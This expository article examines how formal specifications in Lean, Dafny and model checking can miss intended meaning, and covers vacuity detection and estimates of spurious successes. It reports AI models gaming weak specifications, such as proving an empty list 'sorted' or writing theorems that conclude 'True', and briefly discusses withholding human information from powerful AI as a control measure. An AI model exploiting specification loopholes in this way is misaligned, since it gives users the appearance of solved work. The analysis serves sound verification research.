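# Gaps between formal specifications and intended meaning in machine-solved tasks

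## What a formal specification is and how it can miss what was meant

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules, that defines which answers to a task count as correct. Mathematicians write specifications when they want a computer to check a proof. Engineers write them for software whose failure would be expensive, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. A program or AI system called the solver searches for an answer, and another program, the checker, checks mechanically whether the answer meets the specification. Nobody has to trust the solver or know how it found its answer, because the checker checks every step itself.

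The intended meaning of a task is what the people who set it wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The specification is an attempt to put that meaning in writing. If it fails to capture the meaning, the checker can accept an answer that nobody wanted, even though every step of the check is sound.

### Three settings

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a kernel should be a few thousand lines of code, small enough for a person to audit. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics with 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions (Rothgang, *Introduction to Mathlib*). The definitions matter here as much as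 the theorems, because a Lean statement about prime numbers is about whatever the library defines as "prime".

Dafny is a language for program verification. The programmer attaches a contract to each routine: a precondition, which must hold whenever other code calls the routine, and a postcondition, which must hold when the routine finishes. Dafny tries to prove that the code meets the contract on every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing checks only some of them.

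Model checking tests a model of a system, such as a railway signalling scheme or a network protocol, described as a set of states and the moves between them. The specification is a temporal property, a claim about how the system behaves over time, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track or that every request eventually gets a reply. The model checker explores the states that the system can reach. If the property fails, it returns a trace, the sequence of steps leading to the failure. Some model checkers search only to a fixed depth, so finding no failure rules out failures only within that depth.

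### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies it as "the output is in order". Formally, for any two positions *i* < *j* in the output, the number at *i* is no larger than the number at *j*. A routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order. Sullivan uses this example in a course text on Lean. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives a similar example, a loop that overwrites the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*.

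The obvious repair is to also require that the output have the same elements as the input. Order plus same elements is the standard postcondition, as in *An Exercise in Invariant-based Programming with Interactive and Automatic Theorem Prover Support* (2012). One natural version of "same elements" requires every value in the input to occur in the output and vice versa. F*'s *Case Study* on quicksort, written for another verification language, starts from that version and points out that it allows a routine to turn 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5. Requiring a permutation, a one-to-one matching between the positions of the two lists that pairs equal values, rules this out.

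In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications. For each one they tested, they asked language models to write a program and a proof that it meets the specification. One task was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its key condition was that a value is in the output if and only if it is in the input and appears exactly once in the output. The writer presumably wanted every input value to appear once. But a value missing from the output makes both sides of the condition false, so the condition holds. One model returned the empty list and correctly proved that this met the specification. Any sorted list of distinct input values would also have passed. A comment in the task file gave a test case with six numbers in the expected output, but comments don't affect what must be proved.

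The permutation version still allows behavior the user may not want. If the list holds records instead of bare numbers, records with equal keys need not keep their original order. The specification constrains only the output, so it puts no limit on running time or memory use. A routine could try every ordering of the list until it found a sorted one, which for twenty numbers means up to 2.4 billion billion orderings. Dafny's termination proof shows only that a routine eventually stops. The specification also doesn't prevent the routine from leaking information. If the list holds secrets and the running time varies with their values, someone who times the routine can learn something about them.

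Even so, sorting is easy to specify, because two short conditions determine the output. The tutorial by Dafny's developers specifies the absolute value of a number. The condition "the result is not negative" accepts a routine that always returns 0. The tutorial's final contract, which rules out every wrong routine, has one case for negative inputs and one for the rest, and looks very much like the program.

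### Verification, validation and the trusted base

Verification means showing that an answer meets its specification, while validation means showing that the specification matches the intended meaning. Lean's reference manual makes the same distinction between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. According to the manual, Lean can establish only that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement anyone intended.

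The manual then describes a series of checks, each of which protects against more mistakes and more kinds of cheating than the one before. The first is the blue check marks that the editor shows beside a proved theorem. The second is a command that lists the axioms a proof rests on, which exposes unfinished proofs elsewhere in the chain. The third is a separate tool that can replay the stored proofs through the kernel. The last is a program called comparator, which matches a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the theorem statement, builds it in a sealed-off environment and can run it through several independently written kernels. The developers recommend comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. For every check, the manual says in some form that the result is meaningful only if the formal statement has its intended meaning.

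That condition belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. At Lean's strictest level of checking, the trusted base includes comparator and its sandbox, the soundness of the logic, the absence of any bug common to all the kernels, and the theorem statement with every definition it uses. For a program that will be run, it also includes the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the assumptions about the environment.

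Proof checkers sometimes fail. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 and since patched, that let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem appear as verified. A second kernel with different bugs can reject a bogus proof that the first accepted, but every kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that there is no oracle for the correctness of a specification except the user, and that a proof cannot serve as one because it takes the specification as given.

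### Five places where meaning is lost

Between a wish and a checked result that does the wrong thing, there are roughly five places to look for the fault. (Published taxonomies of badly formalized theorems divide the ground more finely.)

The most familiar gap is a wrong translation, in which the informal statement is right but the formal one means something different. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, stress that the formal version can be well formed and even provable, yet still be a different theorem from the one in the source. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem when they had language models translate specifications between verification languages. One Dafny original had a long condition for valid input, but it relied on text-handling functions that nobody had filled in. The model translating it gave those functions dummy values and reduced the condition to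 "true", so every input became valid.

Other specifications are correct but incomplete. The same benchmark has a task for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers into a third. The specification requires only that the output have the right length, so any list of numbers of that length satisfies it. To see how common such faults were, Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful answers for each language and data source, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The sample is small and contains only tasks that a model had solved, which probably inflates the share of weak specifications, since these are easier to meet.

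The informal source can be mistaken or ambiguous, and a faithful translation then preserves the fault. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean returning 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Both readings make valid specifications, and no checker will reject either. Checking does sometimes reveal outright mistakes. In the Dafny tutorial, a routine takes *x* and *y* and returns *x* + *y* as "more" and *x* − *y* as "less". The names suggest the postcondition that "less" is below *x* and "more" is above it. Dafny rejects the program because this postcondition is false when *y* is zero or negative, and the programmer has to add the missing precondition.

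A specification can also be satisfied trivially. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The property that every request eventually gets a reply therefore holds in a model where, because of a modelling mistake, no request can ever arrive. Similarly, if the precondition of a sorting contract contradicts itself, no list meets the precondition, so any code satisfies the contract.

Finally, a specification can miss behaviour that its model of the program leaves out. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library that passes all its tests but has a branch that depends on bits of the secret key, so its running time leaks the key. A proof about inputs and outputs would not reveal the leak. Catching it requires a specification language that can describe timing, and de Moura argues that verification platforms need special sublanguages for such properties.

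A specification can miss what was meant in more than one way at once. For example, the empty list passes as a sorted list both because a condition is missing and because the existing condition holds trivially.

### Solvers that know nothing about people

A human programmer given the order-only sorting specification will not return an empty list, because the programmer knows why people sort things and reads the request charitably. One idea for using powerful AI systems safely is to give them only formal tasks and withhold information about people, so that they have less to manipulate people with. Without that information, they also can't work out what a specification was meant to ask for. Such a system has no reason to prefer a true sort to an empty list, since both satisfy the specification, and the empty list is easier to prove correct. The specification therefore has to include everything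 people want, even the parts that seem too obvious to mention.

The vericoding experiments come closest to this situation, though not very close. The models were given only the formal task, but they were general language models whose training data surely included explanations of what sorting is for. One of them still returned the empty list. Adding plain-language descriptions to one group of tasks did not significantly improve the rate at which programs passed the checker, but that rate does not measure whether the programs came any closer to what people wanted. De Moura writes that "A proof cannot be gamed", which is right in the sense intended, that a proof covers all inputs while a test suite covers only a few. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the program that returned the empty list did meet its specification.

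### Removing an error and moving it

An error here is any difference that matters between what a delivered answer does and what people meant by the task. Using a formal specification instead of an ordinary request removes an error if the error would have reached the answer under the ordinary request, does not reach it under the specification, and is not replaced by another. It moves an error if the answer is still wrong but the fault now lies in the specification or outside the model, where the checker does not test for it. Suppose a sorting routine drops the last element of every list. The checker rejects the routine, removing the error, if the specification requires the output to be a permutation of the input, but accepts it if the specification requires only that the output be in order, in which case the error has moved into the specification.

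Moving errors from code to specifications may still be worthwhile. The Dafny tutorial says that the tool replaces the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing bug-free annotations, but argues that annotations are often easier to get right because they are shorter and more direct. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to automate proof writing, so that the hard part becomes knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. Kleppmann counts this as progress because a specification is far quicker to write than a proof. The seL4 operating system kernel, for example, needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. But whether errors go away depends on whether people get specifications right more often than code, which a comparison of specifications with proofs doesn't show.

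AI agents recently wrote a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, with a proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original for any input under a gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes having an AI agent test it on malformed input, in about 105 million runs. The testing found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which is part of the trusted base and underlies every Lean program. The specification deserves only part of the credit for the lack of memory errors in the verified code, because Lean's type system rules out many such errors whether or not anyone writes a theorem.

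## Why a proof cannot show that its own specification is right

A proof of correctness shows that an answer satisfies a specification, and both are formal objects. The intended meaning is not a formal object, so no proof can directly show that the specification matches it. Someone who doubts a specification can write a second one that is closer to what people want and prove that the first implies the second. This can help a great deal, but then someone has to check the second specification, and perhaps a third. Eventually a person must read a formal statement and judge whether it means what people intended. People have disagreed for almost fifty years about how much this matters.

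### The informal step

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) pointed out in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a program is formal but its requirements start out informal, so the step from the requirements to the program must be informal. They thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that others disputed it.

De Millo and colleagues mainly complained that nobody reads verifications. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, reworking the proof and using the result elsewhere, and they find errors along the way, though sometimes slowly. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". No community would ever examine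 those 20,000 lines. They predicted that the message would never appear for real-life programs.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) was wrong to doubt that real software could be verified. The seL4 kernel is "fully verified in all its functions", according to Paulson (2025) in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when an editor chose the 1979 paper for an anthology, a colleague of the editor accused it of polemical overreach. But the paper's account of what a programmer learns from a message that a program is verified has held up better. The programmer would know that the program meets its specification, but not within what limits it works or what happens beyond them.

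The paper also argues that proving that a program fits its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. In real projects, when a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in view, or change the specification to suit the program. A misunderstanding can pass from one to the other, and the proof then confirms that they agree. The same thing can happen when a single AI system misreads a request and writes both the specification and the program from that misreading.

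### Programs, models and the moon

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, concludes that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture of the world that ignores most of it. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, so it can succeed even if the model leaves out something important, such as the moon.

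Smith therefore wants computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency". In one of Smith's examples, a program has to factor a number *C*, and the specification asks for numbers *A* and *B* with *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, as the specification allows. The programmer adds that neither number may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new version. Smith's example ends there, but if the specification also required both numbers to be whole and greater than 1, no program could meet it when *C* is prime.

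The same problem arises on a larger scale when a company orders a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract can specify the temperature, power use, price and volume, yet a cold plastic bag might still satisfy it. The contract can also be too strict. If the refrigerator must always stay between 3 and 6 degrees, unplugging it violates the contract. People use common sense to fill in what a contract leaves unsaid, which a checker cannot do.

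Not every specification is inadequate. Every model leaves things out, but most omissions don't matter for the task. Smith also grants that mathematics is a special case, because its subject matter is abstract structures. A statement about whole numbers can't fail because it left out the moon, though it can be about the wrong numbers, as in the factoring example. In a column that egdaylight quotes, Nancy Leveson goes further than Smith about software in the physical world, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Supporting that claim takes accident records, because the logical argument doesn't establish how often accidents have this cause.

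In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) accepts that a specification may not describe what the customer wanted, but denies that this prevents proofs about the outside world. He distinguishes two kinds of specification for a program that directs airport landings. An "illocutionary" specification covers what the program tells pilots, such as clearing a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. A "perlocutionary" specification covers the effect, that planes land safely. Whether the program meets the first is a purely mathematical question. Meeting the second also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of planes that aren't using the system. Given a mathematical theory of all these, one can prove that meeting the first specification guarantees the second. The theory could still omit something relevant, such as the moon,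 and security properties can be lost between one level of description and the next. But the theory puts the assumptions about pilots and radios in writing, so people can test them.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, instead located the gap between the program and the machine. He argued that deduction applies to algorithms because they are logical structures, but cannot guarantee what a program running on a computer will do, because that program is a physical cause of events. Paulson replies that this counts only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Peter Ladkin, quoted in Graydon's *Scalability of Formal Methods* (2014), adds that correctness is a relation between a program and a specification, so it makes no sense to ask whether a program is correct on its own. Both replies seem right as defenses of proofs about programs, but neither helps with the specification,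 since Smith's program would still factor 14 into 1 and 14 on a machine that never failed.

### Two questions about a checked proof

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines receiving computer files that supposedly contain a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Pollack splits the problem of believing the files into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?"

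A machine can check whether a proof establishes its formal specification. A reader who distrusts the original software can recheck the proof with a small independent program. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes this approach, known as the de Bruijn criterion. Pollack answers De Millo and colleagues in the same way, arguing that people don't have to read 20,000 lines of proof if they can read and discuss a short checker instead, and that many of them can run their own checkers.

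No machine can answer the second question, because one side of the comparison is informal. A human reader has to, but can skip most of the files and read only the statement of the theorem, any assumptions left unproved, and the definitions the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Lemmas and definitions that occur only inside the proof don't matter, since the checker makes sure the proof uses them legitimately. Pollack argues that the remaining work is no harder than for a conventional proof, whose readers also have to understand what the theorem states.

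For Fermat's Last Theorem this is nearly right. But readers of a journal already agree on what a whole number is, whereas a formal development can define whole numbers in its own way. People also read text on a screen, while the checker works on an internal structure that may not match what the text appears to say. The Lean community's *Did you prove it* points out that a Lean user can redefine the natural numbers or their basic operations, then prove a statement that looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. Lean's manual therefore advises readers who have doubts to examine custom notation and type classes, which Lean uses to work out what a symbol such as "+" refers to. Some external checkers can print a statement without the notation defined in its source file.

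### How far short specifications help

The Dafny tutorial has the best reply to all these worries, which is that a specification is often shorter than the answer and so easier to get right. Smith gives a good example, though not in defense of verification. "Make one milk delivery at each store, driving the shortest possible distance in total" is a specification, while the answer is a long list of turns. Someone who knows none of the streets can still judge whether the sentence describes what the dairy wants. Checking the route is tedious, but a machine can do it.

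People can also discuss short statements, reuse them and notice when they have odd consequences, which is the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification lacked. Pollack wants mathematicians to build shared libraries of definitions for this reason. Mathlib already has statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that its maintainers have checked, so anyone with a proof of either can prove that version and avoid a dispute over wording.

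A specification can be tested as well as read. One test is to try to prove consequences it should have. Someone who expects the factoring program to return 2 and 7 for 14 can try to prove that the specification forces this, and will fail because 1 and 14 also satisfy it. Such a failure shows that something is wrong, but any number of successful proofs may still miss a fault. Another test is to write a second specification independently and prove the two equivalent. McCarthy recommends redundant specifications, and Pollack suggests something similar for mathematics, with several definitions of the same concept and proofs of how they are related. For example, whole numbers can be defined as tallies, which are simple to reason about, or as strings of digits, which are practical for calculation. Trying to prove that digit-by-digit addition agrees with adding tallies would expose an error in either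 definition, unless the other had a matching error.

If two people each got 5% of statements wrong, independently, both would be wrong in only one case in 400, and the proof would still expose their errors unless they matched. Real mistakes are less independent, because people often overlook the same things; two engineers at Thule, for example, might both have forgotten to account for the moon.

Readers can miss an error even in a short specification. Lahiri describes a two-line Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires that everything in the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the lists have elements in common.

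Many specifications aren't short. De Millo and colleagues cite the payroll of the French national railroad, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, and observe that specifications for real systems are often about as large as the systems. To verify a C compiler such as CompCert, someone first has to describe formally what every C program means. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, such descriptions can be very long, and long specifications have bugs for the same reasons that long programs do. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Martyn quotes Derek Jones's more hostile view that people write two programs, call one the specification, and treat it as correct because of that name. Comparing two long programs is still useful because it finds errors wherever they disagree, but the argument from shortness no longer applies.

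Deep layers of definitions cause the same problem less visibly. A theorem in modern geometry may take one line to state but depend on hundreds of definitions, all of which add to the length of the specification. Few people can read them. According to the Lean community's guide, if a theorem's statement isn't in Mathlib, a Lean expert has to confirm that the statement matches the mathematical claim.

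When no formal document contains the missing fact, people have to check the real world. Paulson reports that the seL4 developers still test their verified code, partly to confirm that it offers other programs the interface they intended.

### How many successes are spurious

Even a low rate of wrong specifications can spoil a large share of the results. The following calculation uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. Let *q* be the share of formal statements in a collection that are wrong, *e* the chance that a solver solves a wrong one, and *s* the chance that it solves a right one. The share of its successes that are spurious is then

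*qe* / (*qe* + (1 − *q*)*s*).

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 statements of hard problems are wrong (*q* = 5%). Wrong statements are often easy to solve because a trivial answer, such as the empty list, satisfies them. If a solver solves 80% of the wrong statements and 2% of the right ones, it has 40 spurious successes and 19 genuine ones. About 68% of its successes are therefore spurious, although 95% of the statements were right. The table keeps *q* at 5% and varies the solver.

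| Solver | *e* | *s* | Spurious successes | Genuine successes | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Good at loopholes | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| Strong | 80% | 50% | 40 | 475 | 8% |
| Very strong | 100% | 90% | 50 | 855 | 6% |

Apart from *q*, only the ratio of *e* to *s* matters. Hard problems have a low *s* by definition, but loopholes in their statements needn't be any harder to find than those in easy problems. So when a solver solves a famous problem but fails at most others of that difficulty, people have good reason to reread the statement. Reviewers need to reread only the statements of the 59 solved problems, not all 1,000. If they catch nine out of ten spurious successes, 4 remain among 23 successes, or about 17%.

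Stronger solvers can have a higher or lower share of spurious successes. A solver that learns to exploit loopholes before it learns to solve real problems moves from the first row to the second. Once it can also solve the real problems, the spurious share falls towards *q*, but the number of spurious successes stays the same or grows.

The share of spurious successes is also easy to confuse with *q*. Bursuc and colleagues' figure of 9% for weak specifications estimates that share, since it comes only from solved tasks.

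The model treats all wrong statements alike, but they differ in how hard they are to prove. Suppose that only 10 of the 50 contain a loophole, and the other 40 have subtle errors that leave the problem as hard as it was. With *s* at 2%, the solver solves 8 of the 10 and about one of the 40, and the spurious share drops from 68% to about 32%. With *s* at 50%, it solves 8 of the 10 and 20 of the 40, and the share is under 6%, but most of the spurious successes now come from subtle errors. The proofs of these statements can be as long and difficult as the proof of the intended theorem, so they don't look suspicious. The reviewers who caught nine out of ten loopholes will probably catch a smaller share of these errors.

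Some wrong statements are also false. The solver can't prove these, but it may disprove them, so *e* depends on whether a disproof counts as a solution. The share *q* probably isn't constant either. Problems at the research frontier tend to need newer and deeper definitions, which fewer people have checked, so *q* may be highest where *s* is lowest.

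## Detecting specifications that hold for trivial reasons

A machine can detect some faulty specifications without information about their intended meaning. For example, it can detect that "every request is eventually granted" holds only because no request ever arrives in the model. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* points out that most model checkers return only the verdict when a property holds, so ordinary model checking doesn't reveal this problem. The requests may be missing because someone misspelled a signal name, an assumption about the environment rules them out, or a bug in the design blocks them.

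*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, 1997) describes a way to detect properties that hold for trivial reasons. The method changes part of the property and runs the model checker again. The same researchers also described it in a longer journal paper in 2001.

### Replacing part of a formula

In temporal logic, the property is written G(request → F grant), where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A formula that holds in a model is vacuous in one of its subformulas if it still holds no matter what replaces that subformula. In the model without requests, the property holds no matter what signal replaces "grant", so it is vacuous in "grant".

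A subformula has infinitely many possible replacements, but if it occurs only once, testing one of them is enough. An occurrence is positive if it lies under an even number of negations, counting the left side of an implication as a negation, and negative if the number is odd. Making a positive subformula true in more situations can never turn the whole formula from true to false. Since "false" is true in no situation, a formula that holds with "false" in that place holds with any replacement. For a negative subformula the direction is reversed, so the replacement to test is "true".

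In the request property, "grant" is positive and "request" is negative, which gives two checks.

| Part | Replacement | Formula to check | When it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| grant | false | G ¬request | No request ever arrives |
| request | true | G F grant | Grants keep coming, whether or not anyone asks |

The first check detects the model without requests. The second succeeds for a system that issues grants in rotation, which may be a good design.

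A longer formula needs at most one check for each occurrence of a basic signal. If the formula is vacuous in some larger part, it is also vacuous in everything inside that part, since changing a piece of the part is one way of replacing the whole part.

Now suppose that G ¬request fails. The model checker returns a counterexample, which is a trace that contains a request. The original property holds on every trace, so a grant must follow the request. The trace could be idle → request → wait → grant. Such a trace is called an interesting witness, and it satisfies the original formula but not the altered one. The engineer can use it to check whether the grant went to the right client or came a thousand clock cycles late.

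IBM's method replaced one chosen subformula and covered a restricted class of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to every subformula and to a much richer logic in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (2003), first presented in 1999.

### How often it happens

Beer and colleagues reported that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Later papers on vacuity have cited these figures, but they summarize one company's experience with hardware in the 1990s, not a controlled study with a stated number of projects and formulas. They also describe first runs, when mistakes in a model are most common, so they are weak evidence of how many vacuous properties remain at the end of a project.

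The "always" hasn't held up in general. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites published studies in which engineers don't regard every detected vacuity as a problem. Some definitions also take a lot of computation to check, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. Shoham Ben-David was one of the IBM researchers, so this criticism is harder to dismiss as a rival's. The two reports may be compatible, since they may concern different methods. IBM's method would have replaced "grant" in the request property, and if the property still passes, nobody ever makes a request. A method that tests every subformula also flags the system that grants in rotation. Ben-David and colleagues focus on what they call temporal antecedent failure, in which the events meant to trigger a property never happen.

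### Signals that occur twice

The shortcut of trying a single replacement fails when a subformula occurs more than once. For example, G(alarm → X alarm), where X means "at the next moment", requires an alarm to stay on once it is on. "Alarm" occurs once negatively and once positively. Replacing both occurrences with "true" makes the formula hold trivially, and so does replacing both with "false". But a flickering signal would violate the original formula, so checking only the two constants would wrongly report it as vacuous.

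Under the full definition, however, adding an unrelated signal to the model can change whether a property counts as vacuous. Suppose the model has only one signal, the alarm, which is always on. Every formula about this model has the same truth value at every moment, so the property holds under every replacement and counts as vacuous. Now add a clock signal that alternates between on and off. Replacing "alarm" with "clock" makes the property fail, so it is no longer vacuous, although nothing about the alarm has changed.

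Armoni and colleagues (2003) therefore proposed replacing the subformula with a new signal that can take any value at any moment, which gives the same verdict with or without the clock. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) showed that this repair isn't enough for logics that describe a tree of possible futures, and offered a stricter definition with efficient algorithms for some fragments. For property languages that include regular expressions, detection is possible in principle, but it adds an exponential amount of computation to what model checking already requires.

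Two parts of a specification can each be redundant individually but not together. If a train door is always locked and the train never moves, then "the door is locked or the train is stationary" is vacuous in either half, because the other half is enough to make the statement true, but it is not vacuous in both at once. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* extends the analysis to such cases.

Engineers can also detect some vacuity before anyone has built a model. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if a mutation turns it into a simpler specification with the same meaning, and proves that this happens exactly when every system that satisfies the specification does so vacuously. For example, "every request is eventually granted, and grants keep coming forever" means the same as "grants keep coming forever." Testing for inherent vacuity takes no more computation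 than other simple checks on properties.

The extra work needn't be large for ordinary properties either. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi found that a thorough vacuity check of formulas in CTL, a widely used logic, added very little to the running time and occasionally took less time than plain model checking. For model checkers that search to a fixed depth, *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, 2007) analyses the proof from a successful run. This identifies some vacuous variables directly, which saves running the checker again for each of them.

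### Changing the model instead

A specification can be free of vacuity and still leave most of the system unconstrained, as in the convolution task described earlier, whose specification fixed only the length of the output. Coverage metrics are used to find such gaps by altering the model while keeping the property fixed. The check flips a signal's value in one state and tests whether the properties still hold. If they do, they don't cover that signal in that state. Katz, Geist and Grumberg (1999) pose the underlying question in their title, "Have I written enough properties?", and *Coverage metrics for temporal logic model checking* studies such metrics.

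Suppose the system that grants requests also has a "busy" light, and the only specified property is that every request is eventually granted. Flipping the light in any state does not affect whether the property holds, so the light is uncovered, and an engineer has to decide whether it matters. Vacuity detection would not flag the light because the property never mentions it.

A low coverage figure can mislead, though. If a grant lasts two clock cycles, flipping it in either cycle leaves a grant in the other, and "eventually" is still satisfied. Neither state counts as covered, although removing the whole grant would break the property. (Programmers apply a similar idea to code when they introduce deliberate bugs and see whether the specification rejects the result.)

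### Contradictory hypotheses

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, every conclusion follows. A theorem about objects that can't exist therefore holds trivially, like a property about requests that never arrive. The contradiction may also be hidden in a type. For example, "Every field with six elements has property P" is true for any P because no field has six elements, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

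*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a subtle case that arose when AI agents translated the *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, a standard reference work, into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral *C*(*z*) in the upper right quarter of the complex plane, which the source numbers by their distance from the origin. The Lean version instead assumed a sequence containing all these zeros in order of increasing real part. No such sequence exists. Far from the origin, some zeros approach the horizontal axis, and a symmetry of *C* pairs them with zeros that approach the vertical axis, where their real parts get arbitrarily close to zero. No zero therefore has the smallest real part, so none can come first in the sequence.

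The proof compiled, and of the methods Mei and Douglas compared, only their vacuity check flagged the statement. The others, including direct review by two language models, accepted it as faithful. The vacuity check replaces the conclusion with an opaque proposition, a name with no definition that Lean can use, and compiles the proof again. If the proof still works, it would work for any conclusion, most likely because it derives a contradiction from the hypotheses. This is much like replacing "grant" with "false".

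The check tests a finished proof, so the statement would have passed if a prover had reached the Fresnel formula by a longer route that never used the contradiction. It also raises false alarms. Together with a simpler test for proofs that take one trivial step, it flagged 39 statements in three outside collections, and expert review found that 21 of those flags were false. Some true and useful theorems follow immediately from a definition.

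A checker can also ignore the proof and try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman built such a checker and, in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), describe an olympiad problem whose Lean version had contradictory hypotheses. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters *a* and *b* that repeats with minimal period *N*. The Lean version expressed "minimal" by saying that the word does not have period *N′* for any *N′* smaller than *N*. But *N′* can be 0, and every word has period 0, since shifting it by no places leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies the condition, so a short proof by contradiction "solves" the problem. Requiring *N′* to be positive fixes the error.

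An automatic search can miss a contradiction in the hypotheses. To rule one out, someone has to produce an object that meets them all. In the smallest case of the olympiad problem, where *N* only has to exceed 2, the word *aab* repeated endlessly should qualify, with period 3. An attempt to prove this in Lean would have failed at *N′* = 0 and exposed the mistake. Such an example serves the same purpose for a theorem as an interesting witness does for a temporal property.

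Another common test is to prove a statement's negation. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which formalizes proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, refutes a step by either proving the opposite of its claim from the same assumptions or proving that a case exists in which the assumptions hold and the claim fails. The paper's justification assumes that neither the axioms nor the hypotheses are contradictory. Without that, the first kind of refutation means little, because contradictory assumptions prove both a claim and its opposite. A prover that proves both has found a contradiction. The second kind requires a case where the step's assumptions hold, so impossible assumptions alone can't make it succeed, though contradictory axioms still could.

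A statement can be trivial even when it contains no contradiction. Someone might formalize the question "which *x* satisfy *P*?" as "there is a set *S* such that *x* is in *S* exactly when *P* holds of *x*". A prover can take *S* to be the set of all *x* satisfying *P*, a one-line proof that *Sage* (2026) calls "the triviality trap". Similarly, a yes-or-no question written as "*P* or not *P*" can be proved in classical logic without settling which half is true. Both statements are vacuous in the model-checking sense, since they hold whatever replaces *P*.

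Language models also write cruder versions. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of formalized graduate algebra problems, lists several that Lean accepts. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote theorems whose entire conclusion was "True", while GPT-5 and Goedel, a model built for theorem proving, more often wrote that some *x* exists, with no condition on *x*. In another pattern, the theorem looks substantial, but the model has defined its central concept as "True", so a reader who looks only at the theorem will miss the problem.

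### Division by zero

Lean requires every function to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib's developers chose what they call junk values for the cases that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. For example, 1/0 = 0, and the square root of a negative real number is also 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

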